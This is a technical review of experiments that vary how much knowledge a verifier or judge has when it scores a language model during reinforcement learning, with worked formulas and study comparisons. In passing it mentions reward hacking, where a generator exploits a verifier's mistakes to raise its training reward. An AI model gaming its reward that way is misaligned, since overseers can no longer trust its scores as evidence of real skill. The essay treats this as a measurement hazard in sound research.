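# Dose-response experiments that vary how much a verifier knows

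## What these experiments ask and how they are built

Developers often improve a language model by using a second system to score its answers. The model that answers is the generator, which much of the literature calls the policy. The system that scores is the verifier, which can be a fixed rule, a trained reward model or another language model acting as judge. A dose-response experiment varies the verifier's amount of knowledge in steps, keeps the rest of the set-up as constant as possible, and measures how much the generator improves at each step. These experiments aim to find out where the knowledge behind an improvement came from.

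In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 30,000 college exam questions from dozens of subjects, including chemistry. They removed the multiple-choice options, so the model had to write out its answers. In one version, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, acted as judge. It was given the question, the last step of the attempt and an expert's answer, and it replied yes or no. On new science and engineering questions, which included chemistry, mathematics, physics and other fields, the smaller model's score rose from 16.3% to between 27.9% and 32.9%, depending on the training algorithm and the form of the judge's score.

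Perhaps the answer key taught the model some chemistry. Or perhaps the model could already produce many of the right answers some of the time, and the key only picked them out. The other scores in the same study don't settle it. The 72B judge, sitting the test itself without the key, got 25.2%, less than the model it had helped to train, so its own chemistry is an unlikely source for the whole gain. The key is a better candidate, but it held answers to the training questions and the test used different ones. Su and colleagues also trained the model directly on the text of the reference answers, and that brought it only to 24.6%. If the content of the key were all that mattered, showing it outright should have worked at least as well as scoring against it. (The direct training used bare answers with no reasoning, which may have held the model back.)

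### From prompt to update

Training with a verifier is a loop. The generator samples several answers to a prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. The verifier scores each answer, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A training algorithm then changes the generator's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the loop repeats with the next prompts.

A common algorithm for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, give the rule for an answer's "advantage", the number that decides how hard the update pushes and in which direction:

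$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average score in its group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the generator gives eight answers to a chemistry question and two are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the two right answers more probable, word by word, and the six wrong ones less probable. To keep the change small, the training method caps the step size and, in many set-ups, penalizes drift from the original model.

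If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing about that question from the scores. The same happens when all eight are right. When Narayanan and colleagues trained their chemistry model, ether0, such groups sometimes made up as much as 90% of a batch. The verifier may have read the reference answer, but the text of that answer never enters the update, and the generator gets only scores for its own answers.

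Verifier scores can also be used without changing the generator. In best-of-N selection, the generator samples N answers, the verifier scores them, and the system submits the one with the top score. The generator's weights stay the same, so any improvement must come from answers that were already among the samples. Selection is a useful comparison for training because both can use the same verifier with the same knowledge, but only training allows the generator to learn. The difference between the two gains is therefore a measure of learning, though a rough one. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a study of a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, points out that training averages noisy scores over a group, while selection depends entirely on the top of the ranking, where the candidates are closest together. The same verifier error can therefore reduce the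 two gains by different amounts.

The gains from selection depend on base coverage, which is how often the untrained generator already produces the correct answer among many samples. Researchers usually measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reinforcement learning also works mostly within this coverage. Trained models beat their untrained versions when each gets only a few samples, but the untrained versions often catch up when k is large. On that view, the chemistry gain would be mostly better recall. However, pass@k at large k is only a proxy, because a model that guesses widely enough will sometimes hit a short answer by luck.

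### Knowing an answer and comparing answers

A reference answer is a correct or exemplary answer that the verifier sees and the generator does not. Scoring is called reference-based if the verifier has a reference answer and reference-free if it doesn't. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, write the two as $r(x, y_{\text{ref}}, y)$ and $r(x, y)$, where $x$ is the question, $y$ the generator's answer and $y_{\text{ref}}$ the reference. The difference can be one extra line in the verifier's prompt.

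A judge without a reference answer has to rely on the knowledge in its own weights. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) shows this by having the judge answer the question first and then grade against its own answer. Grading improves when the judge's answer is right and gets worse when it is wrong. Su and colleagues argue that a reference makes grading an easier kind of task, because checking a solution without one is as hard as finding its first mistake.

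A verifier's knowledge can take several forms, and the checks behind ether0 illustrate three. For questions about the product of a reaction, the verifier has the answer, a record of the main product. For questions that ask the model to make a molecule more soluble, no stored answer exists, so the verifier uses a separate predictive model to estimate the solubility of whatever molecule the generator proposes. The verifier also needs to be able to compare a response with the target, because chemists can write the same molecule as text in more than one way, and matching the characters exactly would reject some correct answers. Even with a perfect answer key, someone has to decide what counts as a match. For one task, Narayanan and colleagues accepted any structure with a similarity score of at least 0.7 to the true one.

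A verifier's skill at comparing answers can matter more than the answer key it is given. Aggarwal and colleagues trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model on the same advanced problems, whose answers were equations, matrices and similar objects, and gave every verifier the same reference answers. The model's average benchmark score started at 13.3. It rose to 16.3 with a rule-based checker and to 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B, a large general-purpose model, but fell to 9.5 with a small verifier trained for the job. On a second set of problems, with mostly numerical answers that are easy to match, the three scores ended within two points of each other. A reader who saw only the first set of results, and didn't know that the verifiers shared an answer key, could easily have concluded that the large judge knew more answers. Skill at comparing is not entirely separate from knowledge, since deciding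 whether two formulas are equivalent takes some mathematics.

A judge can also have the answer and fail to use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that judges often rejected responses that matched the reference they were given, apparently because the reference contradicted what they had learned in training. So an experimenter has to distinguish the assigned dose, which is the knowledge given to the verifier, from the delivered dose, which is the part of that knowledge that affects the scores.

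### Dose and response

The vocabulary comes from medicine. A dose-response trial randomly assigns patients to several doses of a drug, including a placebo that contains none. Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance, in everything except the dose. The placebo group shows how much patients would have improved without the drug. If the benefit rises with the dose, the drug is the likely cause, because few other explanations would produce the same gradient. If the benefit levels off at a low dose, a small dose may be enough.

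The experimenter might give the verifier reference answers for none, a quarter, half or all of the training questions, choose the covered questions at random, and train fresh copies of the generator at each level. At the zero level, the generator must still be trained with a verifier that lacks the knowledge, because training can raise scores even when the rewards carry no information. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a case in which random rewards raised one model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The closest equivalent of a placebo is a sham reference, a text with the same form and length as a real reference but no information about the correct answer.

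Most published comparisons set one strong verifier against one weak one. They can't show whether knowledge caused the difference in results, because the two verifiers differ in other ways too. The stronger model may know more chemistry, but it may also be harder to fool, spread its scores more usefully or favour a different style of answer. *QUBRIC* (2026) swapped judges while keeping the written criteria the same, and found that one judge less often gave a whole group of answers the same mark, while another rewarded longer responses. Either tendency can change what the generator learns, though neither involves factual knowledge. Adding more levels doesn't solve this if every level is a different model, because the other traits may increase along with knowledge. A cleaner design uses the same verifier throughout and varies the information it is given.

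Even then, a rising curve would show only that the verifier's knowledge contributed to the gain, not that the knowledge moved into the generator. A verifier with more reference answers also picks more accurately among answers the generator could already give, and that alone would make the curve rise. Test questions that the untrained generator never gets right, however many samples it draws, help distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy also rises with the dose on those questions, better picking is a poor explanation.

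Each kind of dose roughly corresponds to a kind of knowledge. Reference answers supply the answer itself and are the easiest dose to control because the verifier's weights stay the same. Retrieval supplies documents, such as textbook passages, that may contain the answer. The verifier still has to find the relevant line and understand it, so it may receive a much smaller dose than the one assigned. Domain training, say on chemistry texts or graded chemistry answers, changes the verifier's weights. This may alter its factual knowledge, its skill at comparing answers and its stylistic preferences all at once, so the resulting dose-response curve is the hardest to interpret.

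The response is the generator's accuracy on new questions, which it answers alone after training. In best-of-N experiments the verifier stays in place, and the response is the accuracy of the submitted answers. The reward during training is a poor substitute because it also rises when the generator exploits the verifier's mistakes, a failure known as reward hacking. For the same reason, an independent marker, one that took no part in training, should grade the final answers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) varies the judge during training and, following this rule, reserves a stronger model solely for evaluation. The chemistry case does not quite meet the rule because Qwen2.5-72B also marked the test answers, although Su and colleagues checked its verdicts against GPT-4o's and found close agreement (a Cohen's kappa above 0.88, where 1 is perfect).

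### What the literature offers

Few researchers have designed a study as a dose-response experiment on verifier knowledge. The closest is *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a study of 814 training runs in which models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The graders range from the model's own majority vote, which brings in no outside knowledge, through judges without a reference answer, to a plain answer key and a judge that sees the reference. This is closer to a ranking than to a dose series, since some of the graders are different models. Yue and Vance also built a graded series by setting how many of twelve correct training answers the grader rejected (none, four, eight or all), but this varies the grader's error rather than its knowledge.

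Most of the graded experiments vary how often the verifier is wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) flips the verdicts of software tests at controlled rates, so that the verifier ranges from perfect to slightly worse than chance. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds controlled noise to the rewards for programming tasks. Both designs include the several levels needed for a dose-response curve. But random noise is an imperfect substitute for ignorance, because it affects all questions alike. A verifier that lacks some piece of chemistry will tend to misjudge the same questions repeatedly, often in the same direction.

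Most of the remaining evidence comes from ablations, experiments in which researchers swap or remove one component of a system to see what it contributes. Some can be read as dose series after the fact. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) holds a small generator fixed and tries eight verifiers, from a randomly initialised network up to one with 4 billion parameters. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) varies the verifier's checklist separately from the model that applies it, which comes closer to separating the information a verifier is given from how well it uses that information. The researchers mostly wanted a better training recipe and chose which levels to test with that goal in mind. The range of generators is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family.

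## How much a verdict can teach a generator

A dose-response curve may rise because a more knowledgeable verifier picks better among the generator's existing answers, or because it gives the generator new knowledge. These explanations differ on which questions the generator should get better at answering. Most of the difference follows from a short calculation.

### Reweighting existing answers

Many training methods maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a single question, the quantity to maximise is

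$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $y$ is an answer, $r(y)$ is the verifier's score for it, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the untrained generator gives that answer, and $q$ is the new set of probabilities. The KL divergence measures how far $q$ has moved from $\pi_0$: it is the average of $\log(q(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over answers drawn from $q$. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible $q$ is

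$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Control theorists had this result by 2007, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

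With yes/no rewards the formula becomes very simple, as Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Let $p$ be the probability that the untrained generator answers correctly. A perfect verifier gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the new probability of a correct answer is

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

Suppose $e^{1/\beta} = 100$, so $\beta$ is about 0.22. If the correct answer starts at a probability of 1%, its weight rises from 0.01 to 1, while the wrong answers keep their combined weight of 0.99. The correct answer's probability therefore rises to about 50%. The verifier may have had the full answer key, but its verdicts raised the probability of an answer that the generator could already produce.

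An answer with probability zero stays at zero, because a hundred times zero is zero. More generally, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) includes a proof that the optimum can't raise any answer's probability by more than a fixed factor, which in this example is 100. An answer that starts at one in a million therefore ends at no more than one in ten thousand. (Strictly speaking, a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so "zero" here means too small to matter.)

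As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the original generator with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. Real networks may not reach it. Dymetman built a toy case with 27 possible sequences, nine of them correct, and a model too simple to represent the filtered model. Under a weak penalty, training put 97% of the probability on one correct sequence and almost none on most of the others. A generator can therefore become more accurate on a single try while its base coverage shrinks.

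### What random errors do to the signal

Now let the verifier make mistakes. It accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$. A wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct one earns $1 - \rho^-$. The difference between them is the Youden index:

$$J = (1 - \rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers and 80% of correct ones has $J = 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. Gupta and Joshi write the average noisy reward as $\rho^+ + J r^*$, where $r^*$ is the true reward, 0 or 1. Every answer, right or wrong, gets the constant $\rho^+$, so subtracting the group average during training removes it and leaves the true signal multiplied by $J$.

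The constant cancels out of the penalised optimum too. The odds of a correct answer now grow by a factor of $e^{J/\beta}$ instead of $e^{1/\beta}$. At $J = 0.5$ the factor is the square root of 100, or 10, and the answer that started at 1% ends at about 9%. The same sum for other starting points and other verifiers gives the following accuracies after training:

| Accuracy before training | J = 0 | J = 0.25 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.75 | J = 1 |
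|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 53% | 78% | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 24% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The verifiers in the table only show the generator which of its own answers to prefer. If extra knowledge makes a verifier more accurate, gains will increase with the dose even when the generator learns no new facts. This could explain why the 1% row looks just like a dose-response curve for knowledge.

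GRPO complicates this a little, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which errors also change. In the large-group approximation of *Rate or Fate?*, the gap between the average advantage of correct and wrong answers is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores for that question. For the verifier above, with 30% false positives and 20% false negatives, errors cut the gap from 2.0 to 1.0 on a question that the generator gets right half the time, as $J$ would suggest. On a question with a 1% success rate, they cut it from about 10 to 1.1. A perfect verifier makes the rare correct answer stand out among zeros, but false positives give many wrong answers the same score as the correct one. A verifier with the same $J$ that made only false negatives would leave a gap of about 7. So a generator can learn rare answers at very different speeds from two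 verifiers with equal $J$, and Gupta and Joshi do report that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal $J$.

Without a penalty, the model in *Rate or Fate?* predicts that every verifier with $J$ above zero eventually brings the generator to full accuracy, provided that correct answers have some probability at the start. This takes roughly twice as many steps at $J = 0.5$ as at $J = 1$. Accuracy doesn't change systematically at $J = 0$, and it collapses when $J$ is negative. With a penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on $J$, as in the table. The same series of verifiers can therefore produce a graded curve in a short or penalised run and a nearly flat one in a long unpenalised run.

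All of this assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that real errors can depend on content, as when a stock phrase makes acceptance more likely. When a verifier lacks knowledge, its errors also depend on the question. A verifier that knows the answers to half the questions and guesses on the rest has an average $J$ of 0.5, but its $J$ is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. A generator that starts at 1% accuracy on every question ends at about 50% on the first half and stays at 1% on the second, an average of 26%. Spreading the same amount of error evenly would give 9%. An experimenter who supplies reference answers for a growing share of the training questions should therefore expect average accuracy on the training questions to rise in a straight line, while one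 who gradually removes random noise should expect a curve that bends upwards.

### Waiting for a correct sample

The optimum is where training would end if it could sample every possible answer. An actual run can reinforce a correct answer only after sampling one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer with probability $1 - (1-p)^8$. This probability is 57% at $p = 0.1$, about 8% at $p = 0.01$ and 0.8% at $p = 0.001$.

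At the lowest of these rates, the generator needs about 125 groups on average to get one that contains a correct answer. Until then, even a perfect verifier produces no updates. A verifier with false positives does worse, because it gives mixed scores to some groups in which every answer is wrong, and training then reinforces wrong answers at random.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) formalizes this problem as the "base model barrier". For one variant of the training algorithm, the bound on the number of training steps is inversely proportional to the probability that the base model gives the correct response. Scoring each step in an answer, rather than only the finished answer, can greatly reduce the training needed, because the generator then has to find one correct step at a time instead of the whole sequence at once.

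Researchers can also do the opposite of a dose series, keeping the verifier fixed and changing the generator's success rate. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the generator restart hard problems from the opening of one of its own successful attempts, and easy problems from the opening of a failed one. This moved success rates towards 50%, where a group of attempts is most likely to contain both right and wrong answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, a 14-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary run's best performance in half the time, with the same kind of reward.

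### Learning a date by elimination

It is tempting to conclude that verdicts can only improve recall, but that goes too far. A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount needed to settle a fair coin toss. It carries the full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. Zhu and colleagues use the standard entropy formula,

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which gives 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate, 0.08 at 1% and 0.01 at 0.1%. (A score from one to ten could carry up to 3.3 bits.) For long tasks the rate is tiny. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts it at under one bit per million generated tokens in some cases, with the caution that this is a ceiling on what the model could learn. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the conclusion that people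 often draw, which is that a signal this thin can only bring out behaviour already in the base model.

Verdicts that each carry little information can still teach a generator a fact if there are enough of them. Suppose a question asks for the day of the year on which a treaty was signed, and the generator has no idea. It guesses among 365 dates with equal probability, so identifying the right one takes $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits. A guesser who remembered every rejection would need 183 tries on average. GRPO is less efficient, because a group of eight wrong dates rules nothing out. But about one group in 46 will contain the right date. When that happens, the correct guess gets an advantage of about +2.65 and becomes more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the generator gives the right date reliably.

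The generator did not know that date before. It gave all 365 dates equal probability, so nobody could have found the right one by studying its samples, and the information can only have come from the verifier. In the formula, though, this is ordinary reweighting of an answer that started at 0.27%. The mathematics contains no sharp line between recalling a fact and learning one. The same is true of Dymetman's result for perfect accuracy, in which the KL divergence from the original generator to the filtered model is $-\log p$. That is 1 bit for an answer that starts at 50%, 6.6 bits for one that starts at 1% and 8.5 bits for the date.

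The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tests a very similar case, in which a model must memorise one random value between 1 and N. In theory, the number of training episodes needed doesn't grow with N if the model sees the value, but is proportional to N if the model gets only right/wrong verdicts. The post reports that the results of 60 training runs matched the theory.

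Elimination therefore works for short answers with few alternatives, such as dates, countries or multiple-choice letters. It doesn't work for an answer the generator would almost never guess, such as the full structure of an unfamiliar molecule. It also teaches only one fact at a time. Finding the date of one treaty doesn't help the generator date another, so a test made up entirely of new facts would not detect this kind of learning.

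### Written feedback

Words can convey far more information than a verdict. If the verifier could reply "right month, wrong day", the generator would have about 30 dates left instead of 365, and roughly one group in four would contain the right date. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) includes a proof that learning from feedback is no harder than learning from the reward alone, provided the reward can be worked out from the feedback. Feedback that also reveals something about the best action can make learning much easier.

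In the closest practical comparison, Chen, Liao and colleagues (*CAPF*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions using a search tool. In the ordinary version, the verifier compared the final answer with a reference and returned 1 or 0. In the other version, the model could also submit a draft during training and receive a short written comment from a separate 30-billion-parameter model that had access to the reference. In one example, the model is asked which country hosted the 2014 Winter Olympics and drafts "Sochi". After receiving a comment that Sochi is the host city, it changes its answer to "Russia". The researchers told the commenting model not to reveal the answer and removed exact matches from its comments.

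Comments were not available at test time, so Chen and colleagues had to stop the model from relying on them. When an attempt succeeded after a comment, the steps after the comment got full credit, while the request for the comment and all earlier steps got 80%. Average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks was 35.6% before training, 44.7% after training on verdicts alone and 48.5% after training with comments. Training with comments but giving every step full credit lowered accuracy from 48.5% to 46.1%.

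The researchers also followed 200 training questions during the run. At step 330, the model got 74% right when it could ask for comments, but only 24% of its attempts succeeded without asking. By step 470, it asked in just 4% of attempts and scored 51% with the comments switched off. It had evidently learned something it could use without the comments. This need not be facts, because the model could still search at test time. It may have learned to write better queries or to check whether the answer should be a city or a country. The comments also drew on whatever the larger model knew beyond the reference answer. So the extra 3.8 points show the value of feedback that carries more information, but not how much of the answer key reached the model through it.

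The form of the feedback is therefore part of the treatment in a dose-response experiment. A verifier that writes comments can lead the generator to answers it would never have sampled on its own, so the zero row of the table no longer applies. An experiment that gives the verifier more knowledge and also lets it write longer comments confounds the effects of the two changes.

### Repeated retraining on verified answers

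A separate body of theory covers a simpler loop, in which a model generates data, a verifier discards some of it, and the model retrains on the rest. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this loop for linear regression, where the model estimates a list of coefficients $\theta^*$. The verifier's knowledge is a ball that contains $\theta^*$ and is centred on $\theta_c$, the verifier's best guess. The verifier accepts a data point only if it lies close enough to the prediction from $\theta_c$. The model receives only these yes/no decisions.

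In the first rounds, filtering can bring the model closer to the truth, because it removes some of the random error the model picked up from a small original dataset. In the long run, the model converges to $\theta_c$, which Yi and colleagues call the verifier's "knowledge center". The verifier's strictness affects how fast the model converges but not the point it converges to.

A one-dimensional case shows why early gains can reverse. Suppose the truth is 10, the model starts at 7 and the verifier's centre is 11. As retraining pulls the model towards 11, its error shrinks from 3 to 0 at 10, then grows to 1. A model that started at 10.5 would only get worse. With a better verifier, centred on 10.1, both models would end close to the truth. In this theory, the final result closely follows the verifier's knowledge, which reaches the model through single-bit verdicts.

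The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the relation is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the verifier never changes. It also assumes that after the first round the model trains only on its own filtered output, and that the inputs lie along fixed, mutually perpendicular directions, with enough accepted examples in each. Gaussian noise gives the model some chance of generating any value, so the problem of answers it never produces cannot arise. Yi and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in an image generator and in a 135-million-parameter language model that summarises news, but the theorem does not cover language models or GRPO.

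Earlier work found a threshold instead of a gradual pull. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a classifier with two possible labels and unlimited synthetic data. Let $\phi$ be the share of correct labels that the verifier keeps and $\psi$ the share of wrong labels that it keeps. If the generator's error rate is below

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

the retrained model becomes perfect, and above that rate it gets everything wrong. The condition amounts to requiring that most of the surviving labels are correct. The verifier from before, which keeps 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, can rescue a generator that is wrong up to 73% of the time. For a generator that is wrong 99% of the time, the verifier would have to keep wrong labels at about a hundredth of the rate at which it keeps correct ones. With only two labels, all the wrong ones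 pull the same way, which makes this harsher than a task where errors scatter.

Feng and colleagues also measured how often a generator produces a correct answer but fails to rank it first. A small model that predicts the eigenvalues of matrices (numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches space) got 20.2% right with its default answer. Its 50 top candidates included a correct one 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most likely was right only 19.2% of the time. A perfect verifier could therefore about triple accuracy just by choosing among the candidates. In a second experiment, Llama 2 wrote news summaries, and retraining on those chosen by the stronger Llama 3 produced a worse model than retraining on those chosen by Llama 2 itself.

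*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, October 2026) returns to linear regression with a verifier that knows the truth exactly and accepts any answer within a chosen distance of it. It draws inputs at random instead of fixing their directions, and it allows for training that updates only some of the model's coefficients, as many low-compute fine-tuning methods do. When training updates all the coefficients, sufficiently strict verification shrinks the initial error by a constant factor each round. When training updates only some, making verification stricter helps up to a point and then hurts, because fewer examples pass and errors in the frozen coefficients skew which ones pass.

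The analysis also shows that some randomness in the generated answers reduces the final error. If the generator hardly varies its answers, the verifier mostly accepts examples that already agree with the generator, and retraining on them changes little. Even a verifier with perfect knowledge needs a generator that sometimes varies enough to produce a correct answer. This is the coverage problem again, in a different model.

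### Curve shapes and the role of base coverage

These models allow for at least four shapes of dose-response curve, and most of them have more than one possible cause. A rising curve could come equally well from better picking, elimination or convergence to the verifier's knowledge centre. A flat curve may mean that the generator never samples the right answers, or that it already gives them nearly every time. It may also mean that long training without a penalty led to the same result with every verifier above $J = 0$, or that changing the verifier's knowledge didn't change its scores.

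A threshold can appear where $J$ crosses zero, or where correct answers begin to outnumber wrong ones among those the verifier keeps. The curve can fall even when the verifier's knowledge is sound, if the better-informed verifier is also stricter and accepts too few answers for the generator to learn from. It can also fall because the generator finds ways to exploit the verifier, an effect that none of these models includes.

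Splitting the questions by base coverage distinguishes the explanations much better than the overall shape of the dose-response curve does. If the verifier's knowledge only improves picking, the dose should matter most on questions the generator sometimes gets right. It should have little effect on questions the generator nearly always gets right, and none on questions it never gets right or gets right no more often than by blind guessing. If the knowledge passes into the generator, accuracy should rise with the dose on that last group too. The statistical test is for an interaction between dose and base coverage, meaning that the effect of the dose depends on base coverage.

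How gains compare across questions depends on the scale. In the table, going from $J = 0$ to $J = 1$ adds 49 percentage points to a question that starts at 50% or at 1%, and 82 points to one that starts at 10%. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong, all three shift by the same amount, $J/\beta$. So a difference between the middle rows may come only from measuring in percentage points, and the informative comparison is with the questions at the bottom.

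Researchers can also easily place a question at the bottom by mistake. If the untrained generator fails 1,000 times in a row, its true success rate could still be 0.3%. A training run that visits the question 100 times, sampling eight answers each time, would then have about a 91% chance of sampling the right answer at least once. Baseline sampling has to be at least as extensive as the sampling during training, or the "never gets it right" category will include questions whose answers the run can easily find.

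The closest existing evidence for the interaction comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Mao and colleagues took versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training, and trained each on computer-generated arithmetic problems. Some runs got correct rewards and others got random ones, which they prove carry no information about correctness. For a version saved early on, correct rewards added 0.4 points on average and random rewards 0.5. For one saved near the end of the main training stage, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards 4.3. The verifier's knowledge of correctness therefore helped only the later version, by about 75 points.

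That is a very large interaction, but the experiment used only two doses, and the generators differ in everything the model had learned in the meantime. It also tested skill at arithmetic, where practice on some problems helps with others, which is much less true of isolated facts. The formula predicts no change at $J = 0$, but random rewards did change scores. They added 26.8 points on average for a version saved slightly later, mostly because four of the eight runs improved enormously, while other versions from that stage lost up to 11.8 points. Because the results vary so much, estimating the zero-dose effect takes many runs.

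A generator's starting score is a poor guide to which of these cases applies. Two of the saved versions each got 3.5% of the arithmetic problems right before the extra training. With the same correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

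## Giving the verifier reference answers

An experimenter can vary the dose of reference answers in four ways: by giving the verifier the answers or withholding them, by providing answers to only some of the questions, by making some of the answers wrong, or by changing who writes them. In the simplest comparison, between giving the answers and withholding them, the references made the verifier much more accurate, but the generator trained with it was, surprisingly, hardly any better.

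### With and without the answer

Aggarwal and colleagues made this comparison in their experiments with language models as judges. The generator was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that had already undergone a good deal of reinforcement learning. They trained it with GRPO on 3,000 mathematics problems, chosen because a rule-based checker can't determine whether an answer matches the reference. One problem asks for all real polynomials that satisfy $p(x^2+1) = p(x)^2+1$, and its reference answer is an infinite family written as a nested formula. The judge read a problem and one attempt at it, reasoned in writing, and gave a score of 0 or 1. With the reference-based prompt, the judge also saw the reference answer but still had to evaluate the whole response.

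References raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, used as an off-the-shelf judge, by 16 percentage points on held-out attempts. A version trained as a judge reached 92% with references, about 10 points more than its counterpart without them. If half of the held-out attempts were correct, as in the judge's training data, the Youden index $J$ is twice the accuracy minus 1. On that assumption, the reported differences imply that the off-the-shelf judge's $J$ rose from roughly 0.44 to 0.76 with references, a large increase in the delivered dose.

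The generator's scores did not follow. These are averages, in percent, over five mathematics competitions (six benchmarks for OctoThinker):

| Generator | Judge | Before training | Trained without references | Trained with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B, off the shelf | 35.20 | 38.84 | 40.70 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B, off the shelf | 35.20 | 41.88 | 41.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 35.20 | 43.41 | 43.24 |
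| Qwen3-1.7B, on easily checked problems | Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 35.20 | 41.18 | 40.87 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, tested without extended reasoning | Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 10.33 | 31.30 | 28.29 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Qwen3-1.7B, off the shelf | 10.32 | 15.08 | 15.08 |

Scores were higher with references only when the judge was small. With that same judge, OctoThinker's averages were identical with and without references, which casts some doubt on the plausible explanation that a weak judge benefits most because it knows the least mathematics. The scores without extended reasoning come from the same trained models as the 43.41 and the 43.24, so they are not independent evidence. They still deserve some weight because the generator was trained without extended reasoning, and references appear to have lowered scores in that mode by three points. On a separate set of physics problems, references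 slightly raised scores with the 32B judges (from 16.5% to 18.3% off the shelf and from 18.8% to 19.4% trained) and slightly lowered them with the small judge (from 17.8% to 16.9%).

Most of these differences are probably noise. Aggarwal and colleagues report one training run per condition, with no error bars on the mathematics averages. One of the five competitions, HMMT 2024, has 30 problems, and its score in all six Qwen3-1.7B runs on the hard problems is a whole number of thirtieths. One attempt per problem would produce such scores, although the stated method is to average 16 attempts. A single extra correct answer there moves the five-competition average by 0.67 points, nearly the whole gap between 41.88 and 41.16. When HMMT 2024 is excluded, the averages for the off-the-shelf 32B judge are 45.67 without references and 45.63 with them. The small judge's advantage from references shrinks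 from 1.86 points to 0.68, and the trained judge's slight disadvantage becomes an advantage of 0.62.

So the experiment can't distinguish an effect of zero from an effect of a point or two. But it is evidence against the idea that the reference answers were the main source of the six to eight points the generator gained from the 32B judges.

The choice of checkpoint adds more doubt. Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50, giving about 20 candidates, and the report omits how the final one was chosen. If the choice favoured checkpoints with high test scores, it would inflate the scores in both conditions and hide any decline late in a run. Such a decline might well occur with a judge that has no references, because the generator could drift into bad habits.

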